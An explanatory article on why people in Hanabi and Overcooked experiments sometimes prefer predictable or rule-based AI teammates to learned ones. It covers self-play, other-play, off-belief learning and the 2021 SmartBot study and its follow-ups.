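# Human preference for predictable AI teammates over adaptive or higher-scoring ones

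## What makes an AI teammate predictable, adaptive or trusted?

An AI teammate is a program that shares a task with a person and chooses its own actions, unlike an ordinary tool, which someone has to operate. Researchers judge AI teammates by the team score, which is the objective result the human and the AI achieve together, and by teammate ratings, which are people's questionnaire answers or choices between partners. In several experiments these measures have disagreed, with people preferring a partner that did not raise the team score, and sometimes one that lowered it. In the best-known case, from 2021, players of the card game Hanabi preferred an agent that followed rules written by people to one that had learned the game through training, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly. One explanation is that people want a partner whose next move they can foresee. How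 much that explains depends on what exactly they foresee, and on whether foresight has any value beyond improving the score.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Many of the experiments use one of two games. In two-player Hanabi, the players work together to build one stack of cards per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own.

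On each turn in Hanabi, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and each discard restores one. The team gains a point if a played card comes next in its stack; otherwise it loses the card and one of its three lives, which many researchers call bombs. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one turn after the last card is drawn. A perfect game scores 25. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, point out that a team that loses all three lives scores zero under the published rules, but kept its points in much of the earlier research. Average scores from two studies are comparable only if both score lost games the same way.

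Bard and colleagues also calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives a typical example. Some of the 1s are on the table, and a player learns that their leftmost card is a 2, but not its colour. Most players would assume they can play it, because otherwise the hint would waste a token. The player who hints has to predict how the receiver will interpret the hint, and the receiver has to work out what the partner meant. Plays and discards can carry messages too, but they are harder to interpret because, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), the same move could also be a plain attempt to score or a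 mistake.

Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a crowded kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook moves, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks act at once and cannot message each other, so each has to infer the other's intentions from movement.

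Overcooked has five standard kitchens, whose names recur in later studies. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook stands closer to a different part of the work. In Coordination Ring they must travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the efficient method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) used the same kitchens but gave one point per soup and had people play 45-second rounds, so raw Overcooked scores can't be compared directly across studies.

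### Self-play and private conventions

Learned agents in these games are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, here the points. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from what it observes to the actions it takes, so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. This takes far more practice than human partners could supply (McDonald and Gonzalez trained their Overcooked agents for 500 million time steps), so the agent usually plays with copies of itself, a method called self-play.

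Self-play has produced superhuman agents in chess, Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why it prepares an agent less well for cooperation. In both trees, the agent chooses the branch that would be best if the human played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake. In the competitive tree, that branch guarantees the agent 3 points, and the mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative tree, the branch would lead to 8 points with perfect play, but the mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst result available.

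Even a partner who never blunders may not share its teammate's habits. A convention is a shared habit that gives an action a meaning or settles who does what, such as driving on the right. Agents that train together can develop conventions no outsider would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. The code works between copies of one agent, but a stranger who gets the hint "red" learns only which cards are red.

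Researchers expose such codes through cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners it did not train with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same self-play method, varying only the neural network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

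Zero-shot coordination is the general problem of cooperating well with a new partner from the first game, with no prior agreement. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a point if they choose the same lever. If the levers look alike, they will match one time in ten. Suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine better levers, and a stranger who also chooses a better lever will match it one time in nine. Strangers who think the problem through should both pull the odd one, which earns them 0.9 points every time.

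Other-play, the training method in that paper, applies the same reasoning to Hanabi. It relabels the colours differently for each player during training, so private colour codes stop earning points. Average cross-play scores for the same base method rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and the best variant reached 22.07. People also scored higher with other-play in a small test, where twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents and averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

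Language models can reason about a partner in words, but they have the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to name it, for 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal. Strangers do best to remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points, because they haven't agreed which animal the light stands for. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2, as the guesser, described "light on = dog" as the natural convention. Text-based agents from different developers averaged well below 5 points. More capable models do not reliably do better. Extra reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 remove the wall more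 often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Rule-based, fixed and predictable

The partner that people preferred in 2021 can be described as rule-based, fixed and predictable, but these are three different properties. An agent is rule-based if it follows rules that people wrote, and learned if its behaviour comes from training. It is adaptive if it changes its behaviour during play in response to its current partner, and fixed if it doesn't. Predictability is how well a particular person can forecast the agent's next action, so it depends on the observer as well as the agent. The red-or-yellow Hanabi agent, for example, is hard for a newcomer to predict but easy for anyone who knows the code.

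A learned agent's policy can stay fixed after training. The other-play agent, for example, finishes training before the game begins, and Hu and colleagues define their setting as one that leaves no time to update the policy afterwards. If a human partner misreads the same hint in game after game, the agent will keep giving it.

An adaptive agent can be predictable. Suppose an Overcooked cook has a single rule, which is to do the job the human isn't doing. Its behaviour changes from partner to partner and often within a round, but a person who understands the rule can nearly always predict what it will do next. This example also shows that an agent with written rules can adapt, though such rules don't guarantee predictability. Carroll and colleagues built models that imitated human players, and these sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added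 a rule that made a stuck model take a random action, which nobody can predict.

Fixed and adaptive agents are hard to separate cleanly. An agent's policy responds to its partner's moves as well as the rest of the game, so even an agent that learns nothing new during play will act differently with different people. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with a model of human play and attributed its better results to how it adapted to the human's gameplay, though its training had already ended. An AI cook that steps aside for someone in a narrow passage is only reacting. If it notices over several soups that its partner never fetches dishes and starts fetching them itself, most people would say it has adapted, whether or not its network has changed. So when an experiment compares an "adaptive" partner with a "fixed" one, readers need to know which kind of responsiveness the fixed one lacked.

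### Predictability, legibility and trust

The most precise definitions come from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that depend on inferences in opposite directions. Motion is legible when an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the action. It is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the example of someone making coffee. An onlooker who sees them pour beans into a grinder infers that they want coffee, while one who already knows they want coffee expects them to pour the beans into the grinder.

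In the mathematical version, the observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, for instance the length of the path its hand takes. A path ξ then has the predictability score exp(−C[ξ]), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility the observer sees only the start of the path and asks which goal G best accounts for it. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | start of path) ∝ P(start of path | G) × P(G),

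and the path is legible if the correct goal comes out on top early. The two properties conflict when a green object and a red one stand close together. A hand that reaches straight for the green one is predictable, but for a while it could be going for either. A hand that swings out wide, away from the red one, gives away its goal at once by taking a route nobody expected. In their user studies Dragan and Srinivasa found that some unpredictability was often necessary to convey what the robot was after, and that too much of it confused people and lowered their confidence. A Hanabi player needs both properties in a partner: legibility to see what a hint is for, and predictability to know whether the partner will act on a hint in return.

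Dragan's definition of predictability assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. People who study teams use the word more loosely, for any ability to forecast what a partner will do next. A person can do this from habit alone, for example by noticing that an agent always discards its oldest card, without knowing why. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the reasons for an agent's behaviour. Reliability is how consistently an agent does its job well. A cooking agent that delivers every second soup to the wrong counter is predictable but unreliable.

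The claim that teammates need to be predictable is much older than the Hanabi experiments. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, listed "mutual predictability" among four requirements of joint work. The others were an agreement to work together, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions the participants share. The paper argued that when two parties' tasks depend closely on each other, neither party, human or machine, can plan without accurately predicting what the other will do. Skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead.

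Klein and colleagues also warned that "by making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable". The more a system adjusts to its operator, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust to the system, because its behaviour keeps changing. The cook that always takes the free job avoids this problem only because its rule for adapting is so simple. Klein and colleagues based their warning on argument and on examples such as pilots baffled by their own flight computers. Two decades later, McDonald and Gonzalez still found little empirical work on how an agent's predictability affects either results or preferences.

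Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Playing an unseen card because of a partner's hint meets both conditions, because the player does not know what the card is and may lose a life. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because using it takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

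Lee and See name three kinds of information that trust can rest on. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the automation works, so trust based on it depends on a person's understanding of the system. Purpose is why the designers built it. Predictability is therefore one of several grounds for trust. Trust should also match what the system can do, and Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk.

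### What a correct forecast is worth

Some invented numbers help to separate predictability as a means to a score from predictability that people value for itself. A person works with one of two partners. In each round the person guesses what the partner is about to do and picks an action to complement it. With partner A, a correct guess brings 10 points and a wrong one, a clash, brings 4. The person predicts A correctly 95% of the time, so the team expects

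0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 points per round.

Partner B is more capable. A correct guess brings 12 points and a clash again brings 4, but the person predicts B correctly only 65% of the time:

0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 4 = 9.2 points per round.

The team scores lower with B only because the person predicts its moves wrongly more often. If the person could predict B as well as A, the team would expect 11.6 points. The expected score with B is 4 + 8p, where p is the share of correct predictions, and it exceeds A's 9.7 once p passes about 71%. This threshold is higher if a clash scores fewer points. If a clash with B scored zero, the person would have to predict B correctly about 81% of the time. A clash can do similar damage in Hanabi, where one misread hint may lose the team a life or make a player discard the only 5 of a colour.

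Below the threshold, a person who cares only about points should choose A, even with no preference for predictability. The example also shows why self-play scores mislead. A copy of B that always predicted B correctly would earn 12 points every round, making B look like the better partner for everyone. The agent can also do some of the forecasting. If B could detect half of the person's wrong guesses in time and change its action to fit, the team's expected score would be 10.6 points, even if the person predicted B no better than before. An adaptive agent can therefore make up for being hard to predict, provided its adjustments do not make the person's correct guesses wrong.

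Now suppose that practice raises the person's accuracy in predicting B to 75%. B is then worth 10.0 points a round and A is still worth 9.7, so someone who keeps choosing A gives up 0.3 points a round. They may value predictability itself, because they like knowing what is coming or not having to work it out. They may also prefer steadier results, since in twenty rounds they will clash with A about once and with B about five times, and some people mind a bad round more than they enjoy a good one. Or they may have misjudged the averages because clashes are memorable.

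A choice between A and B doesn't show which of these motives a person has. Because both partners score 71%, a preference for A can't be due to a higher average, but the other motives remain possible. The 2021 Hanabi result comes close to an equal-score comparison, but its two agents differed in much besides predictability. To show that people value predictability itself, an experiment would have to vary how well people can predict a partner while holding constant its skill and how much its results fluctuate.

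## Why did Hanabi players prefer a rule-based partner to a learned one?

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested whether reinforcement learning could produce a better teammate than written rules. They chose SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest self-play score, and Other-Play, a learned agent with the highest cross-play score of any agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, but neither happened.

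### SmartBot and Other-Play

SmartBot, written by Arthur O'Dwyer, keeps track of what each player knows. According to Bard and colleagues, it records the public information about both hands and adds what it can see. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, the blue stack is empty, and the hints so far show that one of SmartBot's cards is either a red 2 or a blue 2. One blue 2 is in the discard pile and SmartBot can see the other in its partner's hand, so its own card must be red. The partner can't see that blue 2 and doesn't know that SmartBot has identified the card. SmartBot plays it anyway, which saves the partner a hint. When paired with a copy of itself, SmartBot averages 22.99 points and gets a perfect score in about 30% of games.

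This reasoning depends on the partner following SmartBot's rules. If the partner doesn't, SmartBot can reach false conclusions, even that one of its cards cannot be any card in the deck. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with learned agents, it always crashed because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple fixes only brought the teams' scores to zero. Siu and colleagues found no earlier test of SmartBot with human partners.

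Hu and colleagues, by contrast, designed Other-Play for partners it had never met. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π that earns the most points with a copy of itself. Other-Play looks for the policy that earns the most with a relabelled copy, which means maximising

the average over all φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where J is the expected team score and φ is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the rules and the points unchanged. In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours, and each player gets a random one in every training game.

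Relabelling colours removes only the codes that depend on telling one colour from another. Numbers are not interchangeable, because every stack starts with a 1, so a private number code can survive. A code in which every colour means the same thing can also survive, and Hu and colleagues found one Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Neither SmartBot nor Other-Play updates its policy during play. The experiment compared a rule-based agent with a learned one, so it provides little evidence about whether people prefer fixed partners to adaptive ones.

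### How the experiment worked

Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. Each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied which agent came first, so that practice would not favour either, and did not tell participants which one they were playing with. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer got another worth $50 as a small incentive to score well.

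After each game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I feel comfortable playing with this agent", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After all six games, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents, including which one they preferred and which was the better Hanabi player. They also rated their own experience with Hanabi on a 7-point scale. Siu and colleagues counted the 19 people who rated themselves above 5 as experts and the other 10 as novices.

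A strong player will tend to do well in all six games, so one person's games are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore analysed the scores and after-game ratings with mixed-effects models, which give each participant a personal baseline and estimate how the result changes with the agent, the player's experience, the set of games (first or second) and the game's place in the set. For the final comparisons, they tested whether the average answer differed from the neutral midpoint, and corrected for asking several questions at once.

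### Similar scores, different ratings

The choice of agent made no significant difference to the team score (p = 0.709). If the two agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 71% of the time. There was therefore no sign that either agent was better, though this doesn't prove that they were equally good. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second (p = 0.009), and the researchers thought this was probably because people adapted their play.

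In the final comparison, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. On average they preferred it, trusted it more and understood it better. They also thought it understood them better, was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game.

Opinion was split only on mental workload. Participants' comments suggest that they often found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After several failed hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, another player got a headache from the stress of Other-Play's bad moves, and a third called SmartBot "dumb but workable". Ross Allen, one of the researchers, said in TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021) that players "hated" Other-Play.

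The ratings after each game were less uniform. Novices rated the two agents similarly. Experts rated SmartBot much as novices did, but rated Other-Play far lower than novices did on five statements: that the team was playing well, that the teamwork was good, that they understood the agent's intentions, that it understood theirs, and that they felt comfortable with it. On the last four, the gap between experts and novices was more than one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The reported p-values are probably too low, because the test seems to have treated the 87 ratings of Other-Play as independent even though each person gave three. The four larger gaps would probably still be statistically significant in a test that accounted for this.

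Some participants disliked Other-Play even though they had scored very well with it. Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot at the end. The participant with the highest total score across all six games also preferred SmartBot. The table shows each participant's total over three games with each agent, out of a possible 75.

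| Participant | Played first with | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference (7 = strongly prefer SmartBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Three of the four played with Other-Play first, so practice should have helped their scores with SmartBot.

### The researchers' explanation

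Siu and colleagues attribute the bad reception to mismatched expectations. Other-Play's training assumes that the partner has also prepared to play with strangers. Human players usually learn by agreeing on conventions before a game and talking it over afterwards, so they expect a partner to share some habits.

Either partner can then misread the other's hints. TechTalks reports that subtle hints, such as pointing out a 2 to get it played, were much harder to get across to Other-Play than to an experienced player. Hu and colleagues played with a closely related Other-Play agent and noticed that it tended to use a colour hint to tell its partner to save a card, or as the first half of a message that a number hint would complete. They found this easy to understand but not typical of seasoned players, so someone who reads such hints in the usual way will get them wrong.

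The researchers also blame private codes that survive the training, but their example is weak. They report that some Other-Play agents use colour hints to mean "discard your fifth card", citing Hu and colleagues, who actually wrote "play". The agent that used this code also came from a different variant of Other-Play. Unlike the agent that participants played with, it was not trained to predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard. The example therefore shows that Other-Play can leave such codes in place, but participants may never have encountered one.

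To explain why experts were so negative, Siu and colleagues use a model of expert decision-making by the psychologist Gary Klein, who also led the 2004 paper that called for mutual predictability. In this model, experts decide quickly because they recognise a situation as typical and already know what usually works. A Hanabi expert knows at once what a hint means if the partner uses hints in the usual way. If the partner doesn't, this knowledge is useless or misleading. Novices have less of this knowledge, so an unconventional partner disrupts them less.

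The ratings fit this explanation well. The experts can't simply have been harsher judges, because they rated SmartBot no lower than the novices did. Siu and colleagues also point out that experience correlated significantly with higher scores in SmartBot games (0.25) but not in Other-Play games (0.19). This adds very little, because the two correlations are nearly the same and, with 87 games for each agent, the difference could easily be chance.

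### Was it predictability?

Siu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs methods that produce "legible and predictable policies", but their experiment supports "legible" better than "predictable". They did not vary predictability while holding the rest of the agent constant, and they never asked participants to forecast a move. They labeled two questions "predictability", but both are about reliability ("The agent is not a reliable teammate" and "Which agent was more reliable?"), and an unreliable partner can still be easy to predict.

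Even on reliability, the results were mixed. After individual games, participants' answers about reliability varied with their experience but not significantly with the agent they had just played with. Their answers to "I do not trust the agent" did not vary significantly with either. SmartBot clearly led on reliability and trust only when participants compared the two agents side by side at the end. Direct comparison can reveal differences that separate ratings miss, but it can also lead people who already prefer one partner to rate it higher on everything.

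The evidence on legibility is more consistent. Experts had more trouble than novices understanding Other-Play's intentions, and in the final comparison participants overall said they understood SmartBot better. This is likely partly because SmartBot's conventions were already familiar. Bard and colleagues describe their hand-coded agents as using human-style conventions, and *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a larger follow-up by four of the original study's researchers, describes SmartBot in similar terms. Participants may have liked SmartBot because it played roughly as people do, whether or not they could predict its moves.

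A rule-based agent can still use conventions that are unfamiliar to people. HatBot, which Bard and colleagues also tested, is rule-based like SmartBot and plays in teams of five. It works out the best move for each of its four partners, numbers these moves, adds the numbers and converts the sum into a choice of hint. Each partner can see every hand except their own, so they can calculate what HatBot recommended to the others and subtract it to find their own instruction. Someone who knows the code can follow it exactly, but a newcomer wouldn't know what the hints meant. A learned agent can also pick up its habits from written rules. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), the learned Hanabi partner had trained by playing with the rule-based one.

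Participants also thought SmartBot was the better player, which could explain their preference even if predictability played no part. Their ratings of how well the team was doing rose somewhat with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), but their ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant relation to it. They may have judged the agent by individual moves instead, since an ignored hint is easier to notice and remember than a well-chosen discard.

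SmartBot must sometimes surprise its partner too, because it plays cards that the partner doesn't know it has identified. But such a move scores a point and saves a hint, so the partner has little reason to resent it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust in Other-Play the most, especially when any payoff was not immediately obvious. If so, people were annoyed more by not seeing the point of a move afterwards than by not having foreseen it.

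The experiment tested only one agent of each kind, so it can't separate these explanations or show that people prefer rule-based partners in general. Hanabi is also unusual because players depend heavily on each other and can say very little. Allen warned against extrapolating the result to other games or domains.

### Did all 29 players prefer SmartBot?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news story about the study says that all 29 participants reported "a clear preference toward the rule-based teammate". In the paper, Siu and colleagues claim only that the average answer favoured SmartBot by more than chance would explain, which could be true even if several people had preferred Other-Play. They give individual preferences only for the four people in the table, whom they picked for their high scores. They also attribute the negative comments about Other-Play to "some participants".

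The novices rated the two agents about equally after each game, which makes a unanimous preference for SmartBot a little surprising. They could still all have chosen it at the end, since a person can give two partners similar ratings and have a favourite. But the paper's statistics establish a preference only for the group as a whole.

The study also doesn't show people giving up a higher team score for a partner they liked better, because it found no difference in average scores. The four people in the table come closest, since each preferred the partner they had scored lower with. But they stated that preference in a questionnaire after their last game, when it could no longer affect their score.

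Three games are also too few to show which partner was better for a particular person. The researchers did not control which decks people got, and some decks make a perfect score impossible. Among the ten people with the largest score gaps between the two partners, six did better with Other-Play and four with SmartBot. The largest gap was for a participant who scored 57 points more with SmartBot.

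## Did the preference hold in a larger Hanabi study with more partners?

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, the larger follow-up to the 2021 study, tested eight agents instead of two, with 241 people. One agent made random moves, SmartBot and HolmesBot followed written rules, and the rest were trained with one of three methods. Each participant played four games with each of two agents.

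After each set of games, participants filled in a questionnaire. The researchers added up six of the answers, including one about predictability, to get a teamwork rating on a scale of roughly 35 points. SmartBot no longer had a lead over Other-Play, which received comparable ratings. Learned agents trained with a method called off-belief learning were among the highest rated.

### How off-belief learning limits private conventions

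An agent trained in self-play can keep using any private code, as long as both copies of the agent interpret it the same way. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevented this by fixing, before training, how an agent interprets its partner's past moves.

At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them. Suppose its partner points out a green card. A random player would be just as likely to do this whether or not the card was playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. But it assumes that everyone will play sensibly from now on, so it still has a reason to give useful hints. If π₀ is the random policy and π₁ the one in training, the agent values its position at

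V(h) = the average of V<sub>π₁</sub>(s) over s drawn from B<sub>π₀</sub>(h).

Here h is what the agent has seen so far and s is the full state of the game, including the hidden cards. B<sub>π₀</sub>(h) is what the agent would believe about s if everyone had followed π₀ until now, and V<sub>π₁</sub>(s) is the points the team can expect if everyone follows π₁ from s on.

The cat-or-dog game shows why the past and the future need different assumptions. In Hu and colleagues' version, the first player can also quit for 1 point, and the second can quit for half a point instead of guessing. A random player would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so the light gives no information about the animal, and a second player who sees only the light should quit. A level-1 agent therefore removes the wall, which still guarantees the team 5 points.

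An agent that also expected its partner's future moves to be random would never remove the wall. With the wall gone, its partner would choose at random between the right answer, the wrong answer and quitting, averaging (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17 points. Removing the wall loses 5 points, so the first player would do better to quit for 1 point. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained on this assumption did quit. Self-play agents used the light, but about half of their pairings with other self-play agents failed because the two had learned opposite codes.

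A level-2 agent is trained the same way, but it interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. A level-1 agent tends to point out cards that its partner can use, so a level-2 agent can take a hint as a sign that the card is useful. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. An agent at any level interprets past moves as if an agent one level below had made them, but expects its partner to play at the same level as itself from then on.

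Hu and colleagues proved that, with the training settings fixed, each starting policy leads to exactly one result. Two laboratories that never communicate should therefore end up with the same conventions. But training is noisy in practice, and some of their agents for the cat-or-dog game still diverged at higher levels.

In Hanabi, the method came close to that ideal. Level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with separately trained level-1 agents. Level-4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76 in the same pairings. The researchers also paired their agents with one trained to imitate people's games from an online platform. Level-4 agents averaged 16.76 points with this imitator, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play. The researchers predicted that off-belief agents would do much better with real people too.

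The higher-level agents read a lot into hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often the cards a player chose to play should fail if hints meant only what they literally said, then subtracted how often they did fail. Across five levels of off-belief agents, this gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. On a literal reading of the hints, 24.1% of the highest-level agents' plays should have failed, against 7.8% for the lowest level, yet the highest-level agents' plays failed less often. Pairs of human players on a public website had a gap of 26.2 points. The gap does not measure how much information a hint carries, but off-belief agents evidently move from literal play towards more human-like play as their level rises.

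Fukushima and colleagues also analysed about 2,000 older games in which people played with one of three AI agents. People were about equally bold with all three, playing cards with a literal failure risk of 38–41%. But their plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that did not choose its hints by reasoning about intent, and as little as 14.4% of the time with one that did. People seem to look for an intention behind any partner's hints, and they lose lives when there isn't one.

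### Why SmartBot may have lost its lead

The tie between SmartBot and Other-Play fits poorly with the 2021 study, in which participants favoured SmartBot on almost every question. It is also not entirely consistent with the paper's own appendix, which says that the Other-Play variant from the 2021 study and one other learned agent had "markedly lower teamwork ratings than the other agents". That would put the variant below SmartBot. Even so, the larger study shows no sign of a general preference for agents that follow written rules, since off-belief agents did so well.

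One likely reason for the difference is the participants' experience with Hanabi. In 2021 the low ratings for Other-Play came mainly from experts, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. In the larger study, 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more, which the researchers considered proficient, and a slightly larger group had no experience at all. If novices and experts reacted as they had in 2021, the average gap between SmartBot and Other-Play would shrink. The researchers collected the data to check this but left the analysis for future work.

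Everyone in the 2021 study played with both agents, and the clearest preferences came when they compared the two directly. In the larger study, most people who rated SmartBot never played with Other-Play. Its eight agents could be paired in 56 ways, counting order, so on average only about four people played with each ordered pair. The 2021 variant of Other-Play was added late and had the fewest human partners of any agent.

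At the end, participants compared their two partners by answering seven questions, one of which asked which partner was more predictable. This is close to the question missing from the 2021 study. But the paper reports only the sum of the seven answers for each pairing, so readers can't tell whether people found SmartBot more predictable than Other-Play, or whether they preferred the partner they found more predictable.

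*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* reports a later Hanabi experiment in which people rated a rule-based agent well above a learned one. The 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.1 for human partners, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow. But the researchers were testing a questionnaire and wanted partners of different quality. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and they expected it to play badly with anyone else. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate a learned agent as skilled as Piers.

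Piers and the human partners both averaged 3.7 on a questionnaire item closely related to predictability. People still rated the human partners slightly more cooperative overall, so something besides predictability probably affected their judgement. The researchers told people that a partner was human just before the questionnaire, which might also have made them rate that partner more kindly.

### Scores with people and scores with other AIs

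Across the eight agents in the larger study, people tended to give higher ratings to partners they scored well with. The correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Much of that correlation came from the random agent, a poor partner that soon lost all three lives. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.20, so differences in score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

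People also scored higher with off-belief agents than with agents trained by the other two methods, so people may have liked the off-belief agents as much for the scores as for how they played. They did not have to give up points to play with a partner they liked.

Scores from games between AIs were a worse guide. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) had argued that cross-play between agents trained by the same method is too easy a test. They proposed pairing each agent with agents trained by different methods, which they called inter-algorithm cross-play. Their training method, Any-Play, exposes an agent to partners with many styles of play.

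In the larger study, the Any-Play and Other-Play agents scored best when paired with agents trained by other algorithms, but people scored lower with them than with off-belief agents and gave them lower ratings. With the random agent excluded, inter-algorithm scores did not correlate significantly with ratings (p = 0.37). The result depends heavily on which AIs are in the pool. An agent that scores well with seven other programs may play in ways that suit only those programs.

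Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like a substitute. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on a large collection of human games. Other researchers can test their agents with these stand-ins cheaply and repeatably. The results can suggest how many points a team would score, but not how people would rate the agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models* therefore looked for features of an agent's play that predict ratings, partly in the hope of using them as training rewards.

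### Variety, coordination and ratings

The researchers measured each agent's style in games between AIs, then checked how well each measure correlated with people's teamwork ratings. Action entropy is the variety of an agent's moves. If it makes each kind of move a with probability p(a), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

This is zero for an agent that always makes the same kind of move, and highest for one that makes every kind equally often. Action-response entropy applies the same formula to the moves the agent's partner makes in reply.

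Instantaneous coordination measures how much an agent's move reveals about its partner's next move. Suppose half of an agent's moves are hints. If its partner always plays a card after a hint and never otherwise, the agent's move fully predicts whether the partner will play, and the measure is 1 bit. If the partner plays equally often after hints and after other moves, the measure is zero.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings, all agents | Without the random agent |
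|---|---|---|
| Team score with the human | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Action entropy | Negative | 0.30 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

For instantaneous coordination, the researchers fitted a curve with a peak in the middle instead of a straight line, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. They expected people to dislike a partner that didn't coordinate at all, but also one that coordinated so tightly from one move to the next that it neglected longer plans. The data followed this pattern, with people preferring agents that fell between the random agent at the low end and HolmesBot and the Any-Play agent at the high end. This suggests that people did not simply want each move to follow closely from the last.

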